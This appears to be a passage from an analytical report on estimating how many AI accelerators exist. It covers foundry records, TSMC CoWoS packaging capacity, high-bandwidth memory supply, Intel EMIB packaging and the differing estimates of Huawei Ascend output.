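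TSMC's eFoundry system gives some idea of how detailed these records are. TSMC says the system lets customers see wafer yields and follow each lot through fabrication, assembly and testing, with updates three times a day. Customers can also reserve identification numbers for individual wafers and send instructions for wafers that the factory hasn't yet processed, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*.

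USJC, a Japanese foundry, lists similar records for its customers. They cover mask making, work in progress, lot history, scrap, shipments, and wafer sort, the test that identifies working dies. A patent application on USPTO.report describes how software can connect such records. When a customer wants to change an order, the system uses the order's identifier to find a part number, then uses that number to find the lot in the factory.

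With access to these records, an analyst could count chips much more directly:

Chips = working dies recorded for the product ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

This formula doesn't need a wafer price, a die area or an assumed die yield. If the foundry's test results showed two million working Trainium2 compute dies, those dies would be enough for one million chips before packaging losses. With Epoch AI's range for packaging yield, 950,000 to 990,000 of those chips would work. The public method gave a range of 980,000 to 1.74 million, even when the number of wafers and the die size were known.

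Lot records would not always show who ends up with the chips. For the TPUs that Broadcom supplies, TSMC's customer is Broadcom, not Google. The part number would identify the design, but an analyst would need Broadcom's delivery records to separate Google's TPUs from Anthropic's. Dies in a die bank would appear in wafer-sort results long before they became chips, so the count would also need a record of that stock.

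## Counting chips from packaging capacity

Accelerators are easier to pick out at the packaging stage than at the wafer stage, because phone processors don't use the same packaging equipment. TSMC could package about 640,000 wafers with its CoWoS process in 2025, a sixth of the number of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers made worldwide, and AI chips used most of that capacity.

### What CoWoS does

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which describes the order of the steps. TSMC starts with a wafer of interposers, thin pieces of silicon that carry fine wiring. It mounts processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on each interposer, then cuts up the wafer and fixes each piece to a substrate, the small board that connects the package to the rest of the machine.

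Accelerators need the interposer because each memory stack exchanges data with the processor over more than a thousand parallel connections, too many for the wiring in an ordinary substrate. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware surveyed the custom AI chips of Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that all depended on CoWoS. But it also reported that Meta was moving to CoWoS with the MTIA 300, which suggests that older MTIA models did not use it. If so, a count based on CoWoS capacity would miss most of the "hundreds of thousands" of chips that Meta says it has deployed.

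### From chips to packaging wafers

The conversion resembles the one for processor wafers, but doesn't need a die yield:

Packaging wafers = chips ÷ packages per wafer ÷ packaging yield

Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer by adding up the areas of the processor dies and memory stacks, allowing 11 by 11 millimetres for each stack. It then calculates how many interposers of the resulting size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer.

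Trainium2 has an unusual layout. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency*, report that CoWoS joins each of its two compute dies to two memory stacks, while an ordinary substrate links the two halves. Each chip therefore probably uses two small interposers instead of one large one. With the 600-square-millimetre compute die assumed in the previous section, each half needs about 900 square millimetres: 600 for the die, 242 for the memory and roughly 60 for gaps. The formula for dies per wafer then gives 53 halves, or 26.5 chips. At a packaging yield of 97%, Amazon's 1.4 million chips needed:

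1.4 million ÷ 26.5 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 54,000 packaging wafers

| Area of each compute die | Trainium2s per packaging wafer | Packaging wafers for 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mm² | 30.5 | 47,000 |
| 600 mm² | 26.5 | 54,000 |
| 800 mm² | 21 | 69,000 |

The largest result is about one and a half times the smallest, compared with three times for processor wafers. The range is narrower mostly because yield is much less uncertain for packaging than for dies. The layout matters more. An analyst who assumed a single interposer for the whole chip would fit only 22 on a wafer and get about 66,000 wafers, which is 20% too many.

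Epoch AI's totals support the two-interposer layout. Its estimates for 2025 imply that Amazon used about 44,000 packaging wafers. Epoch assumes eight weeks between packaging and delivery, and on that basis its quarterly Trainium2 figures imply that about 1.2 million chips were packaged that year, or about 27 working chips per wafer.

### How much capacity TSMC has

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity and tends to give growth rates instead. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports the company's forecast that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold over that period. Converting that growth rate into a number of wafers requires a starting figure.

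Analysts rely on industry estimates instead. Epoch AI uses 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025. Both ranges appear in Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which gave the second as a forecast. *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year*, in Tom's Hardware, gives a later estimate of about 80,000 for the end of 2025.

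Forecasts for the end of 2026 have moved much further. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected 88,000 wafers a month. That November, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from 100,000 to between 120,000 and 130,000, according to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. By June 2026, TrendForce was relaying estimates of 120,000 to 140,000, and TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* gave 130,000 in September. Some of the increase reflects TSMC's decisions to build more, not forecasting errors. Still, anyone who kept using 88,000 when the true figure was 130,000 would miss enough capacity for about a million Trainium2s a month.

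The newest figure for 2026 looks lower, at "over 106,000" wafers a month. It comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (October 2026), which also gives a target of 227,000 for 2027. The 2026 figure may be an average for the year, which would fit a rise from about 75,000 to between 130,000 and 140,000.

To get a yearly total, Epoch AI assumes that capacity rises in a straight line from one year-end to the next. For 2025, the low estimates give about 600,000 wafers, the middle ones roughly 640,000, and the high ones 690,000.

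### The untraced share

In Epoch AI's components model, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Another Epoch AI page gives "over 90%", mainly because it compares the year's chips with capacity from an earlier period, which was only 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

The quarterly shares were 98% in the last quarter of 2024, then 99%, 83%, 86% and 84% during 2025. The share fell in the second quarter of 2025 almost entirely because the straight-line estimate of capacity rose by roughly 24,000 wafers, while the four companies' estimated use barely changed, at about 124,000 wafers a quarter. If TSMC installed its new equipment a few months later than the estimate implies, the fall may not have happened.

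The 87% figure can't confirm the sales estimates behind it, but it is a much tighter check for large errors than the wafer total. Estimates 15% higher for all four companies would exceed the packaging supply. An error in one in-house programme can still go unnoticed. For example, Epoch AI's discarded estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2s would have required about 43,000 more packaging wafers, which would have fit within the 83,000 wafers (13% of supply) that remain untraced.

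The table converts that residual into chips for different levels of supply, holding the four companies' use at 557,000 wafers. The last column uses 10.6 chips per wafer, the average implied by a Morgan Stanley forecast for Nvidia's larger 2026 packages.

| Assumed supply in 2025 | Untraced wafers | Chips the size of a Trainium2 | Chips the size of Nvidia's 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 43,000 | 1.1 million | 460,000 |
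| 640,000 | 83,000 | 2.1 million | 880,000 |
| 690,000 | 133,000 | 3.4 million | 1.4 million |

In the middle case, 2.1 million chips as fast as a Trainium2 would equal about 1.4 million H100s. Nobody has evidence of a hidden programme on that scale, and the wafers have several ordinary uses. Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and other designers that Epoch AI doesn't track account for some of them. Google's and Amazon's partners hold unfinished chips that the model leaves out. Some server processors and some network chips with high-bandwidth memory also need advanced packaging. TSMC probably also left some new equipment idle while expanding, and the rest of the residual is estimation error.

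Epoch AI estimates a probability of about zero that the four companies used more than the whole supply in 2025, so the annual residual is probably real, though its contents are unknown. It is much less confident about single quarters. Unused capacity should explain less of any residual in 2026. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" that July when asked about competition from Intel.

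### Analysts' allocations by customer

Banks also publish estimates of how many wafers each customer has booked, including customers that Epoch AI leaves out. Amazon's statement about Trainium2 provides a check on one of these estimates.

In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast 1.1 million Trainium2s for that year. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is cumulative, so any chips delivered in 2024 must be subtracted before comparing the two. Epoch AI's timeline has about 315,000 in 2024 and 1.085 million in 2025, which puts the forecast within 2%, but the timeline rests partly on analysts' estimates, so it isn't an independent test. If Amazon received only 200,000 in 2024, the forecast was 8% too low. If Amazon's total included about 130,000 chips delivered in January 2026, the forecast could have been about 15% too high. Any of these errors would be small for a forecast made at the start of the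 year, and smaller than the error in Epoch AI's first estimate from data centres.

An earlier Morgan Stanley forecast was much less accurate for Trainium2. The bank used the CoWoS bookings of Marvell, Amazon's design partner, to estimate 2025 volumes of 400,000 Trainium2s and 500,000 to 600,000 of a chip it called Inferentia 2.5, according to Saleem in *NVIDIA's 2U Air-Cooled MGX GB200 NVL2 Still Suffers From "Thermal Issues"*. The total is about a million, close to the number of Trainium2s that Amazon seems to have received. The bookings may have been a good guide to Marvell's total output but not to which chips it would make.

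News reports of these allocations don't always make clear what kind of wafer they mean. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports that Morgan Stanley's February projections gave Trainium2 30,000 wafers. For 1.1 million chips, that is 37 chips per wafer, which is too many for a packaging wafer but about right for a processor wafer with high yield. Someone who mistook them for packaging wafers would count only 770,000 chips.

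Customers can also give up capacity they have booked. Wccftech reported that AMD and Broadcom were releasing some of their capacity because of weak demand, and that Nvidia was taking it over for a different version of CoWoS. An estimate based on the earlier allocation would include chips for Broadcom's customers that TSMC never packaged.

The figure for Broadcom's packaging allocation combines its customers' chips. JP Morgan estimated that Broadcom used 96,000 packaging wafers in 2025, while Epoch AI estimated that TPUs used 81,000. Meta's chips may account for part of the difference, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

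Estimates of Nvidia's 2026 wafer allocation differ by slightly more than Amazon's entire allocation. Tom's Hardware's May survey gives Nvidia about 595,000 wafers, while GMT8 Press reports a Morgan Stanley figure of 510,000, a difference of about 85,000. GMT8 Press also reports 50,000 wafers for Amazon's Trainium3 through Alchip and 30,000 for a chip called Trainium2.5 through Marvell, or 80,000 in total.

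### Packaging outside TSMC

When nearly every accelerator went through TSMC's own lines, TSMC's capacity figure covered almost the whole supply. TrendForce's June 2026 report puts capacity at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month at TSMC and another 50,000 to 60,000 at outside packaging firms, so an analyst who counted only TSMC would miss about 30% of the total. Adding the two figures can also count a wafer twice if TSMC and another firm each do part of the work. The supply of interposers is spreading too, since GlobalFoundries has agreed to make them for TSMC in the United States from 2028.

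Samsung offers comparable packaging and makes processor dies and memory. It has a $16.5 billion contract to manufacture Tesla's AI6 chip, according to Tom's Hardware. If Samsung packages those chips too, they won't appear in TSMC's figures.

Intel's alternative, the embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB), connects dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate instead of a large interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, also carries power up through the bridges, which the latest memory requires. Because EMIB has no interposer wafers to count, analysts convert Intel's capacity into the number of CoWoS wafers that would package the same chips. TecnoAndroid relays estimates equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. TSMC is expected to reach 260,000 a month by the end of 2028.

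Intel's packaging revenue would be difficult to use instead, because EMIB costs much less per chip than CoWoS. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that EMIB costs in the low hundreds of dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on a large Nvidia chip. A billion dollars of packaging would cover about 3.3 million chips at $300 each, but about 1.1 million at $950.

Packages are also growing, which makes wafer totals harder to interpret even at TSMC. Engineers measure packages in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimetres, the largest area a chipmaking machine can print at once. TSMC is mass-producing packages of 5.5 reticles and plans to reach 14 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. A wafer holds about ten square packages of the current size but only three of the planned size. If every customer switched to the planned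 size, TSMC could double its wafer capacity and still produce 40% fewer packages, though each would be far more powerful.

Large rectangular packages fit poorly on round wafers, which is one argument for using rectangular panels. Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) note in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* that circular interposer wafers limit both package size and how much of the wafer a factory can use. A square panel as wide as a wafer would hold 16 of the 5.5-reticle packages instead of ten. Capacity figures given in panels would therefore need a new conversion for each combination of panel and package size.

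### Which in-house chips are moving

Google's TPU is the main in-house accelerator linked to Intel by name. Google reportedly chose EMIB-T for its ninth-generation TPU, codenamed Humufish (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, August 2026) described the TPU's use of EMIB as confirmed. Google had earlier declined to comment on talks with Intel (Jacobs, *Intel is in talks with Google and Amazon to power AI chips*).

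| Designer | Evidence of a move to EMIB | Chip identified |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Press reports | Ninth-generation TPU |
| Microsoft | Public agreement with Intel, November 2026 | None |
| Amazon | Named by Intel as a customer, December 2026 | None |

Microsoft will use EMIB for its own data-centre chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* notes that the announcement doesn't specify the chips, quantities or dates. Microsoft's chips could be Maia accelerators or general-purpose processors. Amazon's could likewise be Trainium accelerators or Graviton processors.

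Intel named Amazon at a briefing in December 2026, according to udn's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位*. Intel also said that it had begun the first production of a nine-reticle EMIB-T package, for a customer it didn't name, and expected output to rise quickly in 2027. udn reported speculation that the first chip to use EMIB-T would be the ninth-generation TPU, which MediaTek is designing for Google. MediaTek has told investors that it helps customers use both CoWoS and EMIB-T, so even the TPUs it supplies may be divided between TSMC and Intel.

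Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 alone (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). At about six chips per equivalent wafer, that order would use all of Intel's estimated capacity for the year, leaving nothing for Amazon or Microsoft. Either the TPUs are small enough for more than six to fit on a wafer, or one of the estimates is wrong.

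CoWoS capacity remains a reasonable basis for checking a baseline inventory of large in-house accelerators made before 2027, since EMIB-T had only just entered production. For later years, inspectors would also need packaging records from Intel and Amkor, an outside firm that is adding capacity to assemble EMIB packages.

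## Counting chips from high-bandwidth memory supply

When Google moves a TPU's packaging from TSMC to Intel, the chip still needs the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers, and few products other than AI accelerators use it. Outside China, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in volume. SK Hynix took 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research data in The Tribune's *Samsung, SK Hynix stand to benefit*. Designers usually publish how much memory a chip has, but rarely its die size or yield.

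For these reasons, memory looks like the best single measure of accelerator production. In Epoch AI's components model, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from 66% in 2024. HBM could also become a tighter limit on production than packaging. TrendForce expects Samsung and SK Hynix to expand their memory-stacking capacity by 42% by the end of 2027, while CoWoS-type packaging grows by 83% (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*).

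Total DRAM output can't be used in place of an HBM figure, because the three companies make HBM and other DRAM from the same supply of wafers. TrendForce estimates that HBM will take 22% of their DRAM wafers in 2026 but supply only 9% of the bits, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲* (2026).

### The size of the HBM market

The three suppliers don't consistently report HBM revenue, so Epoch AI estimates the quarterly market from whichever supplier has disclosed the most:

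HBM market = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's share of the market

SK Hynix said that HBM made up about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron has given more direct figures, including HBM revenue of nearly $2 billion in the quarter that closed around the end of August 2025. The market shares come from Counterpoint Research.

A small error in Micron's market share changes the estimated market size considerably. Micron's $2 billion is about 21% of the $9.5 billion market that Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2025. If Micron's true share was 19%, the market would have been $10.5 billion. The extra $1 billion is more than the value of all the memory that the model leaves untraced in that quarter.

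Annual totals for the high-bandwidth memory market are more certain than the quarterly estimates. Micron put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI checks its quarterly estimates against Micron's totals.

SK Hynix cites a Bank of America forecast that the high-bandwidth memory market will reach $54.6 billion in 2026, up 58% from 2025. In 2025, TrendForce expected suppliers to ship more than 30 billion gigabits in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：HBM4新規格拉高製造門檻 預期溢價幅度逾30%*. At the average 2026 price of $1.67 per gigabit that Sean reports (about $13 per gigabyte), those shipments would be worth at least $50 billion, which is close to the Bank of America forecast.

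TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, put 2024 HBM shipments at 11 billion gigabits, according to ZDNet Korea's *메모리 시장 내년까지 HBM 호황 후 3년 조정기 진입* (2025). Dividing $18 billion by that volume also gives about $13 per gigabyte.

### The memory in 1.4 million Trainium2s

Epoch AI converts chips into spending on memory with this formula:

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

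Failed packages waste memory as well as dies, so the packaging yield appears here too.

Tom's Hardware reports that Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, 1.5 times as much as Trainium2, which puts Trainium2 at 96 gigabytes. Trainium2 has four stacks, so each holds 24 gigabytes. The table applies the formula to Amazon's 1.4 million chips with a packaging yield of 97%.

| Memory for 1.4 million Trainium2s | In working chips | Including failed packages |
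|---|---|---|
| Gigabytes | 134 million | 139 million |
| Stacks | 5.60 million | 5.77 million |
| Cost at $10 per gigabyte | $1.34 billion | $1.39 billion |
| Cost at $20 per gigabyte | $2.69 billion | $2.77 billion |

The amounts in gigabytes and stacks are fairly certain if Amazon's chip total is right, but the cost depends on the price per gigabyte. Epoch AI attributes $2.1 billion, or about 6% of the 2025 market, to Amazon. Its timeline implies that factories packaged about 1.2 million Trainium2s that year, so the model seems to use a price of $16 to $19 per gigabyte, well above the $13 average for 2024 and 2026.

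TrendForce attributes 8% of the 2025 high-bandwidth memory market, or $2.8 billion, to Amazon. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the $700 million difference from Epoch AI's estimate would buy the memory for roughly 360,000 to 730,000 Trainium2s. Those chips may not exist, because Epoch AI doesn't model memory that Amazon or its partners had bought but not yet packaged, and TrendForce may have used a different price.

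### What the untraced tenth could supply

In 2025, about 10% of the $35 billion high-bandwidth memory market went to buyers or uses that Epoch AI hasn't traced. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, that $3.5 billion would buy 175 million to 350 million gigabytes. The table shows how many chips this could supply, depending on the memory in each chip and before any packaging losses.

| Chip | Gigabytes per chip | Chips from the residual | H100-equivalents |
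|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 96 | 1.8–3.6 million | 1.2–2.4 million |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 | 1.2–2.4 million | 1.5–3.1 million |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2.1–4.2 million |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 216 | 0.8–1.6 million | 2.0–4.1 million |
| Meta MTIA 400 | 288 | 0.6–1.2 million | 1.8–3.7 million |

The memory capacities come from Tom's Hardware, except Trainium2's, which is calculated. At a given price, the highest chip count is three times the lowest, but total computing power varies by less than a factor of two because chips with more memory also tend to be faster. Memory is therefore a better guide to the total computing power of unknown chips than to their number.

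Even the lowest total in the table is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power that Chinese owners hold, excluding smuggled chips. But as with packaging, the residual includes errors, partners' stocks and chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, so it isn't evidence of a hidden fleet.

The residual is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures used to calculate it. The four designers have 90% of the market in Epoch AI's model, but TrendForce's shares for them add up to 95%, which cuts the untraced amount in half. Using Goldman Sachs's market total instead of Micron's adds $1 billion, enough memory for another 500,000 to one million Trainium2s.

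Price errors have an even larger effect. If the four companies paid 10% less per gigabyte than the model assumes, their memory cost about $28.4 billion instead of $31.5 billion. The residual would then rise from $3.5 billion to $6.7 billion, and each dollar of it would also buy more memory.

The residual is also not a firm upper limit on uncounted chips. Epoch AI finds about a 5% chance that its estimate of the four companies' use exceeds the whole 2025 supply. In that case, the estimate would leave no memory for Meta or anyone else, even though other companies were clearly making accelerators.

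The residual also shrank during the year. The second-quarter figure below is what remains after subtracting the other quarters from the annual total.

| Quarter of 2025 | HBM market | Untraced share | Untraced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $6.5 billion | 15% | $0.9 billion |
| Second | $7.9 billion | about 19% | about $1.5 billion |
| Third | $9.5 billion | 8% | $0.8 billion |
| Fourth | $11.2 billion | 3% | $0.3 billion |

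The second half of the year had only about $1.1 billion of untraced memory, enough for roughly 600,000 to 1.1 million Trainium2s. If the quarterly figures are right, memory limits the number of uncounted chips in those months more tightly than packaging does, since about 15% of CoWoS capacity was still untraced. But Epoch AI warns that the fourth-quarter figure depends heavily on how it assigns Nvidia's year-end stock. It attributes much of a far larger untraced amount in late 2024 to Chinese stockpiling, which the next section covers.

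Epoch AI's discarded estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2s was too high by 1.1 million chips. The extra chips would have needed about 109 million gigabytes of memory, worth 3 to 6% of the 2025 market, and about 7% of the packaging supply. Neither check would have caught the error, because it would have fitted within either residual. Packaging is still a somewhat stricter check on Trainium2, which has little memory for its size.

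### Counting stacks instead of dollars

Suppliers know how many stacks they delivered, of what type and to whom. With those records, an analyst wouldn't need a price or an estimate of the total market:

Chips = (stacks delivered − stacks still in stock) × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

If records showed that suppliers had delivered 5.77 million stacks for Trainium2, with none left in stock, packaging yields of 95 to 99% would imply 1.37 million to 1.43 million working chips. An analyst who knew only that Amazon had spent $1.8 billion on the memory, and thought the price was between $10 and $20 per gigabyte, would estimate between 910,000 and 1.82 million chips.

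A count by customer would also identify the buyers behind most of the residual. Inspectors could then ask each of these buyers which chips its stacks went into, instead of subtracting four estimates from a fifth. If the buyer was a design partner such as Broadcom, inspectors would also need packaging records to see which customer's chips used the memory.

Market researchers sell part of this information. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) covers each supplier's output and the distribution of HBM consumption in bits. Even an accurate total in bits can't be converted to a number of stacks without a breakdown by stack type, because 100 million gigabits could be 520,000 24-gigabyte stacks or 350,000 36-gigabyte stacks.

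### When prices change

In 2026, ordinary DRAM had the sharpest price rises. Server DRAM contract prices rose 53 to 58% in the second quarter, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia to raise AI server prices by more than 15%*. HBM prices rose more slowly because suppliers negotiate them once a year (DRAMeXchange, *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*, 2026). HBM3E, the main type of HBM in 2025, used to cost four to five times as much as server memory (TrendForce, 2025). By the second quarter of 2026, HBM sold for close to the price of ordinary DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026).

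This can distort market estimates even if HBM prices don't change. Suppose a supplier earns $40 from HBM for every $60 from other DRAM, and the price of other DRAM then doubles. HBM's share of DRAM revenue falls from 40% to 25%, although the supplier sells just as much HBM. An analyst who kept using 40% would estimate HBM revenue at $64 instead of $40, which is 60% too high.

TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027, or about $30 per gigabyte. At that price, a billion dollars would buy enough memory for about 350,000 Trainium2-class chips, down from about 780,000 at the 2026 average. Sean reports that contracts for HBM4, the newest type, could range from $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, so an analyst would also need to know which contract a chip's memory came from.

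The 2026 average price is consistent with reported prices for each type of HBM. HBM4 makes up 31% of shipments and costs at least $2.05 per gigabit, so the rest would average about $1.50 per gigabit. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) gives the same price for Samsung's HBM3E.

An average price can still be badly wrong for a single buyer. In late 2025, SK Hynix charged around $350 for a 12-layer HBM3E stack and Samsung about $200, according to *漲逾150%！韓媒：三星HBM4對輝達供應價格看齊SK海力士* (陳, 2025). Such a stack holds 36 gigabytes, so the prices were about $10 and $6 per gigabyte. If all the untraced memory had been bought at Samsung's price, it would have been enough for about six million Trainium2s, well above the table's upper figure.

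### Memory bought in advance

Companies can also buy memory long before they package it. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia had $3.8 billion in raw materials, and Epoch AI's central assumptions imply that about $1.4 billion of that was HBM for accelerators. Its ranges give values from $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion. At $13 per gigabyte, $1.4 billion would buy enough HBM for about 370,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. A baseline inventory would have to include stored stacks like these as well as die banks.

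Payments can be made even longer before production. Sean reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October 2026, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases. Micron's customers have committed $32 billion under long-term agreements, mostly in cash deposits, according to The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* (2026). Analysts can't convert these sums into a count of existing chips because much of the money is for memory not yet made, and Micron's agreements also cover products other than HBM.

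### Changes in the amount per chip

TrendForce estimates that designers of in-house chips are moving from 96 or 192 gigabytes of memory per chip to 216 or 288 in 2026, 聯合新聞網 reports. An analyst who assumed 96 gigabytes for a programme that had moved to 288 would count three times as many chips as the memory really supplied.

Memory per chip can also fall. Because memory is scarce, designers are considering eight-layer stacks for 2027 instead of 12-layer ones, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026). If each layer's capacity stays the same, a chip with eight-layer stacks needs a third less memory, so the same number of gigabytes can supply 50% more chips. TrendForce expects these stacks to cost 10 to 20% more per gigabit, because each still needs its own base die, which connects the layers to the processor. Counting stacks instead of gigabytes avoids the capacity problem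 as long as the number of stacks per chip stays the same.

### Accelerators without HBM

A count based on HBM would miss accelerators that don't use it, even if the supplier records were complete. Meta's MTIA 100 and 200 use LPDDR5, a low-power memory also found in phones. Cerebras builds the working memory into its processor, which is about as large as a whole wafer. Groq's first accelerators also relied on memory built into the processor.

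For Meta, this could mean missing several hundred thousand chips. Based on the earlier rough estimate of 20,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents, they would account for less than 0.5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The gap should shrink as Meta moves to newer models that use HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that the MTIA 400 has 288 gigabytes of it and that the MTIA 500, due in 2027, will have up to 512.

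Cerebras and Groq chips are harder to count because neither company has a reliable public total. Epoch AI puts a rough ceiling of 10% of the world's AI computing power on all chips outside its sales totals. That group also includes chips with HBM, such as Microsoft's Maia, so accelerators without HBM, like those from Cerebras and Groq, should account for less than 10%.

Chips without HBM could make up a larger share if governments used HBM to enforce a limit. A chip with ordinary memory can count for as many H100-equivalents as one with HBM, because the measure excludes memory, but it would spend more time waiting for data on many AI tasks. A developer trying to avoid a count based on HBM might accept the slower performance, and the price rises expected in 2027 would give other designers a commercial reason to use ordinary memory too.

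## Why estimates of Huawei's Ascend output differ

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend accelerators it makes, and outside estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 to 805,000. Much of the memory in those chips came from a stockpile that Chinese firms built in late 2024, just before US export controls took effect. Huawei had also stored processor dies made in Taiwan, so it could assemble a chip a year or more after its die was made. Some estimates include chips made from these foreign parts, and others may not.

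### What each estimate counts

Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B, which has one processor die, and the 910C, which joins two of these dies in one package. The 910B's rated speed is about a third of an H100's, and the 910C's is almost four-fifths. The 910C does worse in actual use. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that it performs 60% as well as an H100.

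Epoch AI has collected most of the published estimates. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives SemiAnalysis's totals, and 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives JP Morgan's.

| Estimate by | 2024 | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 507,000 | 805,000 | Finished chips, with dies from Taiwan and China |
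| Bernstein | 450,000 | 700,000 | The 910B in 2024, both models in 2025 |
| 36kr | about 400,000 | – | The 910B |
| Financial Times | 200,000 | – | The 910B |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | The 910C |
| JP Morgan | – | 600,000–650,000 | Dies made in China, not finished chips |
| US Commerce Department | – | 200,000 | Possibly only chips made entirely in China |
| Epoch AI | about 450,000 | about 800,000 | Both models, based on other analysts' estimates |

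Bloomberg's figure looks low partly because it leaves out the 910B. Bernstein estimates 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs for 2025, so its 910C figure is close to Bloomberg's. SemiAnalysis estimates 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs. Its total is just 15% higher than Bernstein's by number of chips, but more than 40% higher in H100-equivalents, at about 560,000 compared with about 390,000.

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is harder to reconcile. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China, and JP Morgan's count of 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese dies gives this some support. Each 910C uses two dies, so those would be enough for at most 300,000 to 325,000 chips. If one package in five fails, as Epoch AI assumes, about 240,000 to 260,000 would work. A total of 200,000 is therefore plausible for chips with Chinese dies, though it would leave out most of what Huawei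 shipped. Patel and colleagues think the figure is far too low.

Reports also mix up dies and chips. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) adds that the whole Ascend line could use up to 1.6 million dies. The 910Cs alone would use 1.2 million, at two dies each. Anyone who mistook the 1.6 million dies for chips would overestimate Huawei's planned output by roughly a factor of two.

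McGuire cites a different SemiAnalysis estimate for 2025, of up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The die count fits SemiAnalysis's own total of 805,000 chips, which in its mix contain about 1.46 million dies. The chip count is close to what Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026, when they expected Huawei to run out of imported memory, so the two years may have been confused.

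The 2025 estimates differ much less once they cover the same things. Adding Bernstein's 910Bs to Bloomberg's 910Cs gives 650,000 chips, compared with SemiAnalysis's 805,000. For 2024, the Financial Times figure is still at most half of every other estimate, and its scope doesn't explain the gap. Most of the 2025 figures were also forecasts made during that year.

### The dies made in Taiwan

American rules barred TSMC from making Ascend chips for Huawei, but according to Epoch AI, Huawei got them by ordering through another company, Sophgo. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers this way. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies.

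The two figures are reasonably consistent. An Ascend die measures about 665 square millimetres, so the formula used earlier for Trainium2 gives about 77 dies per wafer. At a 70% yield, 2.9 million working dies would require about 54,000 wafers, which would have cost around $9,300 each. That price is plausible for an older process, given that a 5 nm wafer costs about $17,500.

TSMC made these dies in 2023 and 2024, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, which is nearly three times the number of chips that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei shipped in 2024. Huawei stored the dies in a die bank and could package them whenever it had the memory. A count based on wafers would therefore have been far too high for 2024 and too low for 2025, when Huawei could ship chips made from stored dies.

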